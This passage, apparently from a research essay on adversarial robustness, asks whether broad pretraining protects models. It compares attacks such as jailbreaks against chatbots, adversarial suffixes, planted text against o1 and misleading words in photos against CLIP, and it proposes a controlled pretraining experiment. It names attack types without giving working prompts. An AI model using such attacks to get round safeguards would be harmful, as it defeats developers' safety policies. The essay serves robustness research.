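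Many of these jailbreaks disguise the question, so a model has to decode it before answering, which Haiku 4.5 often failed to do. Losses were also larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. A jailbreak can therefore also act as a capability attack, and this side effect bears on the breadth hypothesis.

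Conversely, a model can seem safe because it can't do the task. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared English with four less common languages in four small models. The share of harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while the share of unusable responses rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Counting only harmful responses would have made poor language skills look like better safety.

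### Which attacks come closest to a fair test?

A fair test of the breadth hypothesis needs a broadly trained model, a change that could occur naturally, a clear right answer, and a comparable model trained more narrowly. The table compares the main attacks on these points.

| Attack | Breadth of the victim's training | Naturalness of the change | Is the right answer clear? | Narrow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
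| Rings against KataGo | Very narrow | Legal moves that people can understand | Yes | The victim is narrow, with no broad counterpart |
| Triggers against BERT classifiers | Broad pretraining, narrow fine-tuning | Odd phrases, some fairly natural | Mostly | An LSTM of different design and size |
| Suffix against Qwen2-1.5B | Broad, but the model is small | Computed tokens | Yes | None |
| Suffixes against Jev | Probably broad, but undocumented | Garbled text | Yes | None |
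| Pixel changes against CLIP | Broad | Unlike anything in ordinary photos | Yes | ImageNet models of nearly the same design |
| Altered photos against commercial models | Broad | Computed patterns, some with traces of another object | Yes for factual questions, less so for descriptions | None |
| Misleading words in photos against CLIP | Broad | Common objects and writing | Yes | ImageNet models of nearly the same design |
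| CatAttack against DeepSeek R1 | Broad | Ordinary sentences | Yes, though one sentence hints at an answer | None |
| Planted text against o1 | Broad | Ranges from ordinary text to computed vectors | Yes, if the model should ignore the text | None |
| Jailbreaks against chatbots | Broad | Varies widely | Depends on the developer's policy | None, though some victims share the same pretraining |

Only the misleading words meet all four conditions reasonably well, and the narrow model was much harder to fool with them. Even this result is difficult to interpret, since the narrow model may have resisted only because it can't read, which would make it a poor control.

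### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would be to train language models from scratch that differ only in the variety of their pretraining text. Each might have 1 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens. Of those, 10 billion would be the same for every model and would cover the skills under test, such as sorting film reviews and doing simple arithmetic. The other 90 billion would come from one kind of text for the narrowest models, ten kinds for the middle group, and the whole web for the broadest. Every model would then learn the skills from the same examples, which the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models could not ensure.

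Attackers would get the same computing power against each model and build every attack from scratch. They would try computed suffixes, ordinary but irrelevant sentences, and rare kinds of problem. Before using the rare problems, the researchers would record how often each kind appears in each model's training text. They would score only questions that every model answers correctly without an attack.

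The results could distinguish between the three versions of the breadth hypothesis. The sufficiency version would hold only if the broadest models withstood nearly all the attacks. A steady rise in robustness with the variety of the pretraining data would support only the comparison version. If broader models did better on the rare problems but not against computed suffixes, that would favour the coverage version.

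The same models could show whether jailbreaks are a less direct test. Researchers would train each model to refuse a harmless topic with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues did. They would train one copy on refusal examples in a single language and format, and another on the same number of examples in many languages and formats. If the variety of pretraining mainly affects errors and the variety of refusal training mainly affects jailbreaks, capability attacks are the more direct test. If broader pretraining reduces both about equally, jailbreaks are just as informative.

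With three levels of variety and three random seeds for each, the experiment would need nine pretraining runs and produce 18 models after refusal training. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so all nine runs together would take about a quarter of the compute used for the largest Pythia model. Many research groups have access to that much compute, but the experiment would miss any benefit that appears only in much larger models.

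Researchers could test this in Go by adding other board games to a network's training while keeping its Go games the same. They would then train a new adversary against that network and against one trained only on Go. The comparison would show whether learning about captures and connections in other games helps remove blind spots.
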